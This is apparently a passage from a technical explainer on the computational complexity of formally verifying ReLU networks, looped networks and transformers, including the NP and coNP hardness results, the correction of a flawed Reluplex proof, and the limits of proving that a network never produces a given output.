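The network for F has three inputs and 32 hidden units. At each of the eight corners of the input cube, where every input is 0 or 1, seven clauses each contribute ⅓ and one contributes nothing, so the output is 7/3. By the rounding argument, no other input gives a larger output.

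Let G be the same formula with (p or q or r) replaced by a second copy of (p or q or not r). The assignment that makes all three variables false now satisfies all eight clauses, so the network for G returns 8/3 at (0, 0, 0). At (0, 0, 1), both copies of the repeated clause are false, so the output is 2. The output at the other six corners is still 7/3.

In both networks, the midpoint (½, ½, ½) gives every literal the value ½. The literal units return 0, and L is ½, so each overflow unit returns ½ − ⅓ = 1/6. Each of the eight clauses contributes −1/6, and the output is −4/3. Both networks also return 7/3 at six of the corners, so running them at any of these seven points doesn't distinguish them. Yet G's output can exceed 5/2 and F's can't.

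### How the work grows

A forward pass takes ten multiplications per clause, one for each incoming and outgoing weight. Each of the three literal units has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the overflow unit has three incoming and one outgoing. F has eight clauses, so a pass takes 80 multiplications. Running the network on all eight assignments takes 640, which a person could do by hand in an afternoon.

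Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, while the cost of a single run grows only with the number of clauses. The larger formulas in this table have four clauses per variable:

| Variables | Hidden units | Multiplications for one run | Multiplications for all assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (formula F) | 32 | 80 | 640 |
| 30 | 480 | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 60 | 960 | 2,400 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
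| 100 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 5.1 × 10³³ |

A computer that does 10¹⁸ multiplications per second would take about 46 minutes to finish the 60-variable case and about 160 million years to finish the 100-variable case, even though a network with 1,600 hidden units is tiny by current standards.

Exhaustive search is the simplest method, and good 3-SAT programs skip most assignments. But the reduction shows that if P ≠ NP, no method runs in polynomial time on all these networks. The Satisfiability Hypothesis gives a more precise bound. It assumes that the exponent in the worst-case running time of 3-SAT grows almost in proportion to the formula's size. The network has four units per clause, so its size s is proportional to the formula's size. Under the hypothesis, no verification algorithm can therefore have a worst-case running time as low as 2^(s^0.99).

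### Why the problem is in NP

Some NP-hard problems are much harder than any problem in NP, but this one is in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked quickly by running the network on an input that produces the behaviour. Evidence in NP must be short, but inputs are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. Proving that the problem is in NP therefore requires showing that whenever some input produces the behaviour, a short one does too.

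The argument starts with a different kind of evidence, a list of which ReLU units are active. A unit with weighted sum z is active if z ≥ 0, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, we can describe every unit with linear constraints. For each active unit we write "z ≥ 0 and the output is z", and for each inactive one "z ≤ 0 and the output is 0". Together with the input and output sets, these constraints form a linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether a linear program has a solution.

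Bollig's second toy network, which roughly returns the larger of its two inputs, shows how this works. If both inputs are at most −1, the output should be at most −1 too. Can it ever be 0 or more? The evidence for "yes" is that A, B and C are all inactive. The network then returns its constant 0.07, which is at least 0, and the remaining conditions are:

- 0.33x + 0.2y ≤ 0
- −0.1x + 1.13y ≤ 0
- 1.03x − 1.03y ≤ 0
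- x ≤ −1 and y ≤ −1

The input (−3, −2) satisfies all of them, so the answer is yes.

With three ReLU units, there are only eight possible lists of which units are on and off, and a computer can try them all. The aircraft networks have 300 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists. One list of 300 entries is enough to show that a network can do something, and checking it takes a single linear program, but finding the right list is hard. A network without ReLU units needs just one linear program, so verifying it takes polynomial time.

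The same argument shows that whenever the answer is "yes", some input short enough to write down proves it. If a linear program whose coefficients are fractions has a solution, it has one whose numerators and denominators are not too long.

### A correct theorem with a flawed proof

In 2017, Katz and colleagues claimed that verification is NP-complete and gave a proof by reduction from 3-SAT. Their conclusion was right, but in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found that the proof failed in two places.

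One flaw in Katz and colleagues' construction involved inputs between 0 and 1. For each clause, they computed 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the three literal values. When every input is 0 or 1, this gives 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. But when every input is 0.5, s is 1.5, so every clause counts as true, including all eight in F.

Katz and colleagues knew that they had to exclude such inputs. For each input x, they added units that compute

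max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass this test. At x = ½, however, both terms are 0, which is within the allowed range. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every input between 0 and 1 passes. Under the original translation, F would therefore yield a network for which the answer is "yes", although no assignment satisfies F.

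The repair was to compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ instead and require the result to be exactly 0. This expression is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. When x is between 0 and 1, it equals minus the distance from x to the nearer of the two.

The other flaw was in the proof that the problem is in NP, where Katz and colleagues proposed the input as evidence without showing that a short one always exists. Sälzer and Lange supplied the argument about active units, and they derived the missing bound on the input's length in an expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They also noted that an extended version of the Reluplex paper repaired the test for in-between inputs differently but still lacked the bound.

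Sälzer and Lange went on to show that verification remains NP-hard for very restricted networks. One hidden layer and a single output are enough. For a formula with n variables, their network computes two sums and returns the first minus the second:

- the sum of |x − ½| over all inputs, using two ReLU units for each
- the sum of max(0, 1 − s) over all clauses

If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum over the inputs is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the sum over the clauses is 0 only if every clause is true. So the output can equal n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

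For F, this network needs 14 hidden units, while Soltanalian's needs 32. However, its highest output does not give the number of satisfied clauses. If we list every clause of F twice, every corner gives 3/2 − 2 = −½, while the input (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) gives ½. Soltanalian's network avoids this problem because an input's distance from 0 or 1 lowers the output once for every clause that contains the variable.

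In a separate construction, Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even if the network's weights and constants take only three values: 0, one positive number and one negative number. Their proof works for any choice of the two numbers and uses networks with eight layers. If the input set may relate inputs to each other, two values, c and −c, are enough.

Almost every trained network has both positive and negative weights, so these theorems make it unlikely that a simple rule about weights could separate the networks that are easy to verify from the hard ones. Many networks with such weights are still easy to verify.

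The properties in these proofs are also simple. Sälzer and Lange give the example of a network that reads X-ray images. Someone checking it might want to ask about all pictures of a bone with a hairline fracture, but no short list of linear inequalities on pixels describes those pictures. They showed that the problem stays in NP when descriptions of the sets can also use "or" and "not", but this still doesn't give a way to describe a fracture.

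### Proving "it can" and proving "it never does"

Suppose a predictor claims that some message will make an agent reveal a password. If the claim is true, the predictor can prove it by presenting such a message, and anyone with the weights can check the proof by running the agent on it. Finding the message may take a very long time, but checking it doesn't require repeating the search.

A million messages that fail to extract the password do not prove that the agent will never reveal it, whatever message it receives. Deciding whether every input avoids the output set is coNP-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in coNP. If every true claim of this kind had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be equal. Most theorists believe that they are different. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP, while nobody knows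 whether the converse holds.

If NP ≠ coNP, then for any given proof format, some networks never do X but have no short proof of this in that format. Even a developer with unlimited computing time, who could examine every case and know that the agent is safe, might have no proof short enough for a customer to check.

In principle, the developer and the checker can get around this by talking to each other. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that someone with enormous computing power can convince a checker with ordinary computing power of any true claim in coNP by answering a series of random questions. If the claim is false, the checker will almost certainly catch a wrong answer. But the known protocols require the developer to do an exponential amount of work.

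Some claims that a network can never produce a certain output have short proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network whose output is v + 2w, where v and w are the outputs of ReLU units. Neither v nor w can be negative, so the output can never be −1 or less. But no known method can find, or even express, such a short proof for every true claim of this kind.

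For larger networks, Isac and colleagues describe how verification software produces a proof:

1. The software ignores the ReLU conditions and solves the linear program that remains. If this has no solution, no input produces the behaviour, and the proof is finished.
2. If there is a solution, the software checks whether it also fits the ReLU conditions. If it does, the software has found an input that produces the behaviour.
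3. If it does not fit, the software picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. It then repeats the process for each case.

If the network never does X, the result is a tree of cases, each ending in a linear program with no solution. Each ending is easy to check because the software supplies a multiplier for each condition, and the weighted conditions add up to an obvious contradiction. For example, adding x ≥ 3 to −x ≥ −2 gives 0 ≥ 1. But the number of endings can double with each ReLU unit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

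The software can often avoid a split by showing that a unit is always active or always inactive for inputs in the set. Isac and colleagues also found that proofs contain many intermediate facts that the final argument never uses. Removing them made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification itself took 7 to 20 percent longer. These savings matter because verification programs are complex and may contain bugs or rounding errors, so a "no" without a proof is weak evidence. In the worst case, the number of endings still grows exponentially.

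The asymmetry also appeared in the running times for the aircraft networks. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to each of five inputs could change one network's advice. When each feature could change by up to 0.1, their program took 135 seconds to find such a change for one input and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, to prove that there was none for another. With very small allowed changes, some proofs took only a few seconds. Five inputs are too few to measure a general pattern, and finding a change still took far longer than checking one, which takes a single run of the network.

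The same distinction applies to the predictor in Newcomb's problem when the wording of the offer could vary. To be sure of its prediction, the predictor has to establish that the agent takes only the closed box under every wording. One wording that leads the agent to take both boxes would refute this claim, but if the claim is true, it may have no short proof.

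## Does the hardness disappear for small or simple networks?

The hard networks of the previous section have an input for every variable of a formula and hidden units for every clause. Limiting only the number of layers, their width or the number of inputs does not make verification easy. If a network has both few layers and few inputs, verification takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs.

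### One hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof for networks with one hidden layer and one output requires every input to lie between 0 and 1. If the hardness came from the shape of this input set, a predictor could avoid it by analyzing the network on a more convenient set, such as a small ball around a known situation.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, ruled this out. They started with networks that have no constants and asked whether the output is ever positive. To prove this NP-hard, they used a problem about dividing people into two teams. Some pairs of people carry a positive or negative number, and the question is whether some division makes the numbers of the separated pairs add up to more than 0. The network has one input per person. For each pair i, j with number w, it adds

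w · [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)] = w · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

to the output. If one team's inputs are 1 and the other's are 0, the output is the total for that division.

For any other input, the output is a weighted sum of such totals. Suppose the pairs ab and ac carry the number 2, the pair bc carries −3, and the inputs for a, b and c are 5, 3 and 0. The output is 2·2 + 2·5 − 3·3 = 5. A cut-off between 0 and 3 separates c from the others, which gives a total of 2 − 3 = −1. A cut-off between 3 and 5 separates a from the others, which gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4. Multiplying each total by the length of its range and adding the results gives the same output, 3·(−1) + 2·4 = 5. Since these lengths are never negative, the output can be positive only if some division has a positive total.

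In a network without constants, halving every input halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Constants can shift this behavior to any other point z by making each unit apply its weights to x − z instead of x, and can add t to the output. The new network then exceeds t somewhere in a ball around z, however small the ball, exactly when the original network is positive somewhere.

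It is therefore coNP-hard to decide whether the output of a network with one hidden layer stays at or below a threshold t on a given input set. This holds for any fixed t and any fixed input set that contains a ball. Since the input set is the same for all instances, it can't encode the hard problem, so the difficulty must come from the layer's weights.

Despite the theorem, analysis over small input sets could still be easy for most networks. In the construction, every hidden unit switches between active and inactive exactly at z. A small ball around an ordinary input to another network may contain few switching points or none.

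Some questions about networks with one hidden layer are easy. Froese, Grillo and Skutella showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether such a network without constants outputs 0 on every input, and later work extended this to networks with constants. We can therefore check whether two such networks compute the same function by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the result is always 0. With a second hidden layer, testing whether a network always outputs 0 becomes coNP-hard. This is because it is already coNP-hard to decide whether the output f of a one-layer network is never positive, and if we pass f through another ReLU unit, the result max(0, f) is 0 everywhere exactly when f is never positive.

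### Narrow layers

In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a network with any number of layers but only one input, a number between 0 and 1, ever outputs exactly 0.

This problem is easy at width 1 but NP-complete at width 4. At width 1, each layer applies a monotone function, so the network's output either never decreases or never increases as x grows. With L layers, its graph has at most 2L + 2 straight segments, and an algorithm can check them all.

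In the hardness proof, a single number x has to represent a whole assignment of true and false. Bournez and colleagues write x in base 4, with the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". If p is true and q is false, x is 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The other three assignments give 5/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

Binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½. In base 4, numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous function to climb from 1 to 3. The network can then go through the digits one at a time:

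1. It computes the first digit a.
2. It computes 4x − a, which deletes that digit and moves the others forward.
3. It adds a · 4⁻ⁿ, which puts the deleted digit at the end.

After n rounds x is back to its original value, and the network can check the next clause. It stores the results in a second number. For each clause, the network shifts the earlier results one base-4 digit to the right, adds ¾, and subtracts the ¾ again if some digit of x makes the clause true. For the formula (p or not q) and (not p or q), the input 7/16 gives ¾, or 0.30 in base 4. The 3 means that the second clause is false, and the 0 means that the first is true. The input 5/16, where p and q are both true, gives 0.

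This takes width 3, but it works only if x is one of the 2ⁿ encodings. Other numbers might produce 0 by accident. Bournez and colleagues exclude them with a function F:

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least ¼ and below ½
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is at least ¾
- F(x) = 1 otherwise

F deletes a leading 1 or 3 and sends every number with a different first digit to 1, where it stays. For example, applying F twice takes 7/16 to ¾ and then to 0, but 9/16 goes to 1 and stays there. After n applications, the result is 0 only at the 2ⁿ encodings. A fourth unit carries this result through the network, which adds it to the output as a penalty.

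F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, using steep ramps of width ε. The ramps create a few false zeros, but each is within ε of a shorter encoding. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Bournez and colleagues set ε = 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)). With this ε, the output is at least ½ for every x if no assignment satisfies the formula.

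The eight-clause formula from the previous section has n = 3 and m = 8, so ε is 4⁻¹²⁸, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. This number can be written in a few hundred binary digits, so the translation is still fast. But trained networks usually store numbers in 32 bits or fewer, which is too few to distinguish ¼ from ¼ − ε. A single 32-bit input also has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can try them all. The theorem therefore shows that narrow layers alone don't make verification easy, but it applies to networks with far more precise arithmetic than is used in practice.

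The problem stays hard even if only a rough answer is needed. A variant of the network outputs, at the encoding of each assignment, the number of false clauses. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves almost an eighth of the clauses false. Bournez and colleagues conclude that for any constant η > 0, it is NP-hard to tell width-4 networks whose lowest output is 0 from those whose lowest output is at least (⅛ − η)m, where m is the number of clauses. With 1,000 clauses, this means telling a lowest output of 0 from one of almost 125. It is still unknown whether analyzing networks of width 2 or 3 is hard when x can be any number between 0 and 1.

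### Few inputs

A small number of inputs does help, because it limits how many combinations of units can be active. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches where its weighted sum z is 0, which is a straight line when there are two inputs. These lines cut the plane into regions called linear pieces. Within each piece the same units are active, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Bollig's second toy network has three lines, all through the origin. They make six pieces, so two of the network's eight on/off lists never occur.

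A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line adds at most k pieces. With m units and two inputs, there are at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, their higher-dimensional counterparts, and for fixed d the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to mᵈ. A layer of 1,000 units with two inputs has at most 500,501 pieces, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable on/off lists.

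*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry) uses this to verify networks with one hidden layer in time polynomial in m for any fixed d. The algorithm goes through the pieces one by one, using known methods to find them without trying every on/off list. The network is linear on each piece, so solving one linear program for each condition on the output shows whether any input in that piece violates the condition.

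They proved a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minima of linear functions. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but the rewritten network can be exponentially larger because a deep network may have exponentially many linear pieces.

In a deep network, each additional layer can split every existing piece again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, it takes time n^(h·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size. This is polynomial only if both h and d stay fixed.

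The upper limit on the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of inputs and layers. One layer of 1,000 units has at most about 8 × 10¹² pieces with five inputs and 3 × 10²³ with ten. Katz and colleagues' aircraft networks have five inputs and 300 units in six layers of 50, for which the limit is about 2 × 10³⁸. The same 300 units in a single layer would make at most 2 × 10¹⁰ pieces.

### Can an algorithm avoid listing the pieces?

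A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, which would take time F(d) · Nᶜ for a network of size N, would be much better. Froese and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists unless FPT = W[1], even for one hidden layer. Their proof starts from a version of the clique problem in which people belong to k groups and the task is to choose one person from each group so that all the chosen people know one another.

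Each person gets a whole number from a list in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. The network has one input per group, and its output adds up two kinds of spikes, each made of three ReLU units:

- For each group, a spike of height 1 wherever the group's input equals a member's number. It falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛.
- For each pair of groups, a spike of height 1 wherever the sum of their inputs equals the sum for two members who know each other. It falls to 0 at a distance of ¼.

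Suppose Ann (1) and Bob (2) form one group, Cleo (4) and Dan (8) form another, and the only acquaintances are Ann with Dan and Bob with Cleo. The input (1, 8), for Ann and Dan, gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The input (1, 4), for Ann and Cleo, gives only 2, because their sum, 5, doesn't match any pair of acquaintances. If the four people were numbered 1 to 4 instead, Ann and Dan would have the same sum as Bob and Cleo, and the network couldn't distinguish the two pairs.

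With k groups, the output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 only if one person can be chosen from each group so that they all know each other. Otherwise the output is at least 1 lower, even when the inputs are not whole numbers. It can exceed that lower limit only if every group and every pair of groups contributes something. Each input then lies within ⅛ of the number of some member of its group, so the sum of any two inputs lies within ¼ of the sum of those two members' numbers, and the two members must know each other.

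The number of inputs is k, regardless of the number of people. A verification algorithm that takes time F(d) · Nᶜ would therefore solve the clique problem in time of the same form. The proof also shows that small, sparse weights don't remove the hardness. Each hidden unit has at most two inputs, with weights of 4, 8 or 16 and whole-number constants, so these networks don't need the extreme precision that the narrow ones do.

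Froese and colleagues also concluded that the exponent of N in the running time has to grow in proportion to d, so listing the pieces is close to the best possible method. They derived this from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted a few weeks later, but it would also follow from Szeider's conjecture about cliques in a grid. Even if the conjecture holds, an algorithm that takes time n^(d/2) instead of nᵈ might exist.

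The same result settled a question in geometry. A zonotope is the set of all points we can reach by multiplying each vector in a list by its own number between 0 and 1 and adding the results. Two vectors in the plane give a parallelogram. Engineers use zonotopes in robotics and control, and often need to know whether one contains another.

The output of a one-layer network without constants can add some units and subtract others. The weights of the added units define one zonotope, and those of the subtracted units define a second. For an input x, the sum of max(0, w · x) over a zonotope's vectors w measures how far it extends in the direction x. The output is therefore positive for some input exactly when the second zonotope does not contain the first. Froese and colleagues replaced the constants in their clique network with an extra input and concluded that deciding whether one zonotope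 contains another also has no F(d) · Nᶜ algorithm, unless FPT = W[1].

Having few inputs also stops helping if the number of layers is unlimited. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is then NP-hard even with a single input. In their proof, the digits of the input encode which variables are true, and the network extracts one digit per layer. The proof doesn't need narrow layers, but it again packs a whole assignment into one number.

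### A hard question that few inputs make easy

A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so we can recover the input from the output. The hidden layer of Bollig's second toy network is not injective, because all three units output 0 at both (−3, −2) and (−4, −3). Injectivity matters for applications that run a network backwards, such as some generative models. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each unit has at most two inputs.

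An inactive unit returns 0, whatever its exact weighted sum is, so only the active units reveal anything about the input. A layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, on every piece, the active units include d whose weights are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Checking every piece takes time proportional to about mᵈ. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found a faster way to search for a piece that fails the test. It keeps a list of units that must be active, which is empty at the start, and repeats these steps:

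1. Discard every unit whose weights are a combination of the weights on the list, since it reveals nothing new.
2. Use a linear program to look for an input where all the listed units are active and all the remaining ones are inactive. If there is one, the layer is not injective.
3. Otherwise, at least one remaining unit is active wherever all the listed units are. By a theorem of Eduard Helly, we can always find d + 1 or fewer of the remaining units for which this is already true.
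4. Try adding each of these units to the list in turn.

Each step adds an independent unit to the list. Once the list has d of them, they determine the input, and the search can abandon that branch. There are at most d + 1 choices at each of at most d levels, so the running time is at most (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the layer's size. With five inputs, (d + 1)ᵈ is 7,776, regardless of how many units the layer has.

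This shortcut doesn't carry over to verification. A unit that reveals nothing new about the input still changes the output, so a verification algorithm can't discard it. It also fails for injectivity once there are two hidden layers, as Froese and colleagues proved with a network that folds a line back on itself. Given a one-layer network f and an extra input t, the new network returns x together with

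t − 2 max(0, t) + 2 max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) is 1, then t = −1 and t = 1 both give −1. If f(x) is 0 or less, different values of t always give different results. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive.

### Networks that are easy by design

Another option is to choose an architecture that is easier to analyze. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. A single linear program can decide whether its output can fall below a threshold, because minimizing the output pushes each unit down to max(0, z). Deciding whether the output can rise above a threshold is still NP-hard. If every pair in the team network carries the number 1 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the highest output is the largest number of pairs that any division can separate, which is NP-hard to find.

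Froese and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can also compute an input-convex network's sensitivity, which is the most its output can change per unit of total change in the inputs. Computing this is NP-hard for general networks, even with one hidden layer.

Verification is easy for networks without ReLU units, because linear programming can either prove that a property holds or find a counterexample. Feeding Wx + b into a second layer with weights V and constants c gives (VW)x + (Vb + c), so any number of layers reduces to one. But such a network can compute only linear functions, so it can't even compute the larger of two numbers.

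A ReLU network is just as easy to analyze if no unit switches between active and inactive within the input set, as Ferlez and Shoukry note. In Bollig's second toy network, all three units are active whenever x is between 5 and 6 and y is between 3 and 4, so the output there is 0.9943x − 0.0019y + 0.07. This is within 0.04 of x, the larger input. If s units can switch within the input set, 2ˢ linear programs per output condition are enough, however many other units the network has.

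| Restriction | Result | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output, any input set that contains a ball | Deciding whether the output stays at or below t is coNP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Width 1, one input | Polynomial time | None needed |
| Width 4, one input between 0 and 1 | NP-complete, and telling a lowest output of 0 from almost m/8 is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| d inputs, h hidden layers of n units | Time n^(h·d) times a polynomial | None needed |
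| d inputs, one hidden layer | No algorithm with time F(d) · Nᶜ | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| d inputs, one hidden layer | Exponent of N grows in proportion to d | Szeider's conjecture (originally the Exponential Time Hypothesis) |
| One input, unlimited layers | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Injectivity of one layer | coNP-complete, but solvable in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial | P ≠ NP |
| Injectivity with two hidden layers | No algorithm with time F(d) · Nᶜ | FPT ≠ W[1] |
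| No unit switches within the input set | One linear program per output condition | None needed |

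## What changes when the network runs for many steps, as an agent does?

An agent runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. A recurrent network passes its state back to itself. A language model that reasons in writing adds each token to the text it reads next. A network that steers a car changes the scene the car's cameras show a moment later.

One pass through a network takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. A loop removes this limit, because the number of passes can depend on the input. Take a ReLU network that holds two numbers, a and b, and has three hidden units:

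- P = max(0, a − b)
- Q = max(0, b − a)
- R = max(0, b)

It returns P + Q, which is the difference between a and b, and R − Q, which is the smaller of the two. Starting from (48, 18), the loop goes through (30, 18), (12, 18), (6, 12), (6, 6) and (0, 6) to (6, 0), where it stays. The 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and the loop finds the greatest common divisor of any two positive whole numbers this way. From (1,000,000, 1) it needs about a million passes.

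No ReLU network can compute greatest common divisors in a single pass. The greatest common divisor of n and 2 alternates between 1 and 2 forever as n grows. The output of one pass, as n varies, consists of a finite number of straight segments, and the last segment can't alternate.

### A loop of width 4 can run any program

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. It has an unlimited tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that sits at one cell, and a current state from a finite list. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary program can.

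Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that for every Turing machine there is a ReLU network of width 4 that imitates it exactly when it runs in a loop. The network's state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the tape to the left of the head
- the machine's current state, followed by the tape from the head onwards
- a scratch value
- an error flag

Each half of the tape is stored as a base-4 number like those in the previous section, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The cell nearest the head comes first, so the network only needs to read the first digit. Suppose the cells to the left of the head hold 1, 0 (nearest first) and those from the head onwards hold 0, 1, 1. Leaving out the machine's state, the two numbers are 0.31 and 0.133 in base 4, or 13/16 and 31/64. If the machine writes 1 and moves right, the network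 puts a 3 in front of the left number's digits, which gives (3 + 13/16)/4 = 61/64. It deletes the first digit of the right number, which gives 4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16.

As in the previous section, some possible starting points encode nothing. The network detects these numbers because it can't round them to valid encodings. There are gaps between the encodings, so a continuous function that outputs only valid encodings must send every starting point to the same one. Before each move, the network applies a small function that returns 0 if a tape's first digit is 1 or 3 and a positive number otherwise. For example, it returns ¼ for 9/16, which is 0.21 in base 4. An error flag keeps the largest value so far, so once it is positive, it stays positive. A run counts as successful only if the flag is 0. Because the network checks one digit per pass, the same network works for tapes of any length.

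The construction needs exact arithmetic. Each move multiplies the number encoding one of the tapes by 4, along with any rounding error in it. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 tape cells.

### Why it matters how the step limit is written

Bournez and colleagues then asked whether any starting point in a given region leads the loop into a target region within T passes. The answer depends on how the question expresses T:

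- If T is in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in exponential time, using evidence that may itself be exponentially long.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every network, as with almost any question about what arbitrary programs do.

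Complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the question, which depends on how the step limit is written. A limit of a million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Running the loop a million times therefore takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the unary question but about 2²⁰ steps for a 20-digit binary one, even though the loop takes the same time in both cases. A 100-digit binary limit allows about 10³⁰ passes.

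When the number of steps T is written in unary, running the network for many steps adds little to the results on single passes, because T copies of the network in a row make one deep network of width 4. When T is written in binary, the copies would make a network exponentially larger than the problem's input. NEXP provably contains problems outside NP, so the binary version has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

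The problem is undecidable even when the starting point is known exactly, because the run has no length limit. In that proof, the region contains a single point, which encodes an empty tape, and the question is whether the machine ever halts.

Approximating the loop's lowest output to within a fixed error below ¼ is still NP-hard with a unary limit, NEXP-hard with a binary limit and undecidable with none. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function, such as tanh or the GELU function common in language models, also leaves the unary version NP-complete at width 6. In this smooth version, the algorithm only has to distinguish loops that come within δ of the target from loops that always stay more than 2δ away. The binary version for smooth functions is open, because errors can grow with every pass and the required number of digits becomes exponential. Bournez and colleagues also extended the results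 to discrete-step simulations of neural differential equations, which describe a state that changes continuously.

The construction depends on multiplying by 4 to bring distant digits forward. A loop that never increases the distance between two states can't do this. Bournez and colleagues believe such loops avoid the NEXP-hard and undecidable cases, but have not proved it.

### Transformers that read long texts

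A transformer can raise the same problems in a single pass, because its input can be a text of any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. For example, checking whether a spam filter always blocks messages that contain three particular words means checking whether it accepts any text with all three.

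The problem is undecidable for a class of transformers that theorists often study, in which each token attends only to the tokens with the highest score. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. With a limit on the length, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, the same as for loops.

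Some questions about even very simple transformers are undecidable if the arithmetic is exact. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* for transformers with two softmax attention layers and no information about word order. These transformers can check any polynomial condition on how often each token occurs. For example, one could accept exactly the texts with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b" where x² = 2y² + 1, such as a text with three a's and two b's. An algorithm that decides whether any such transformer accepts at least one text could therefore decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation.

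The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use and which gives every value the same number of bits however long the text is. But Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that the problem is still NEXP-hard if the transformer may use any method of encoding word positions.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found one reason why it stays so hard. They studied transformers in which each token attends to exactly one other token. Such a transformer can accept only texts made of numbered blocks, by checking that each block's number is one more than the last:

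0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

With four binary digits, the shortest accepted text has 16 blocks. With n digits it has 2ⁿ, although the transformer grows only polynomially with n. Bergsträßer and colleagues built transformers that check each row of blocks against the row before it, so that the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 8 that is more than 10⁷⁷. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

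An agent will never read 10⁷⁷ symbols, so the version with a length limit usually matters more for safety, but it is still hard. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that certifying that an output never occurs within the limit is coNP-complete for finite-arithmetic transformers with two attention layers of one head each.

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) gives similar results for state space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token. The table compares the three settings.

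| Question | Unary limit | Binary limit | No limit, exact arithmetic | No limit, fixed-width arithmetic |
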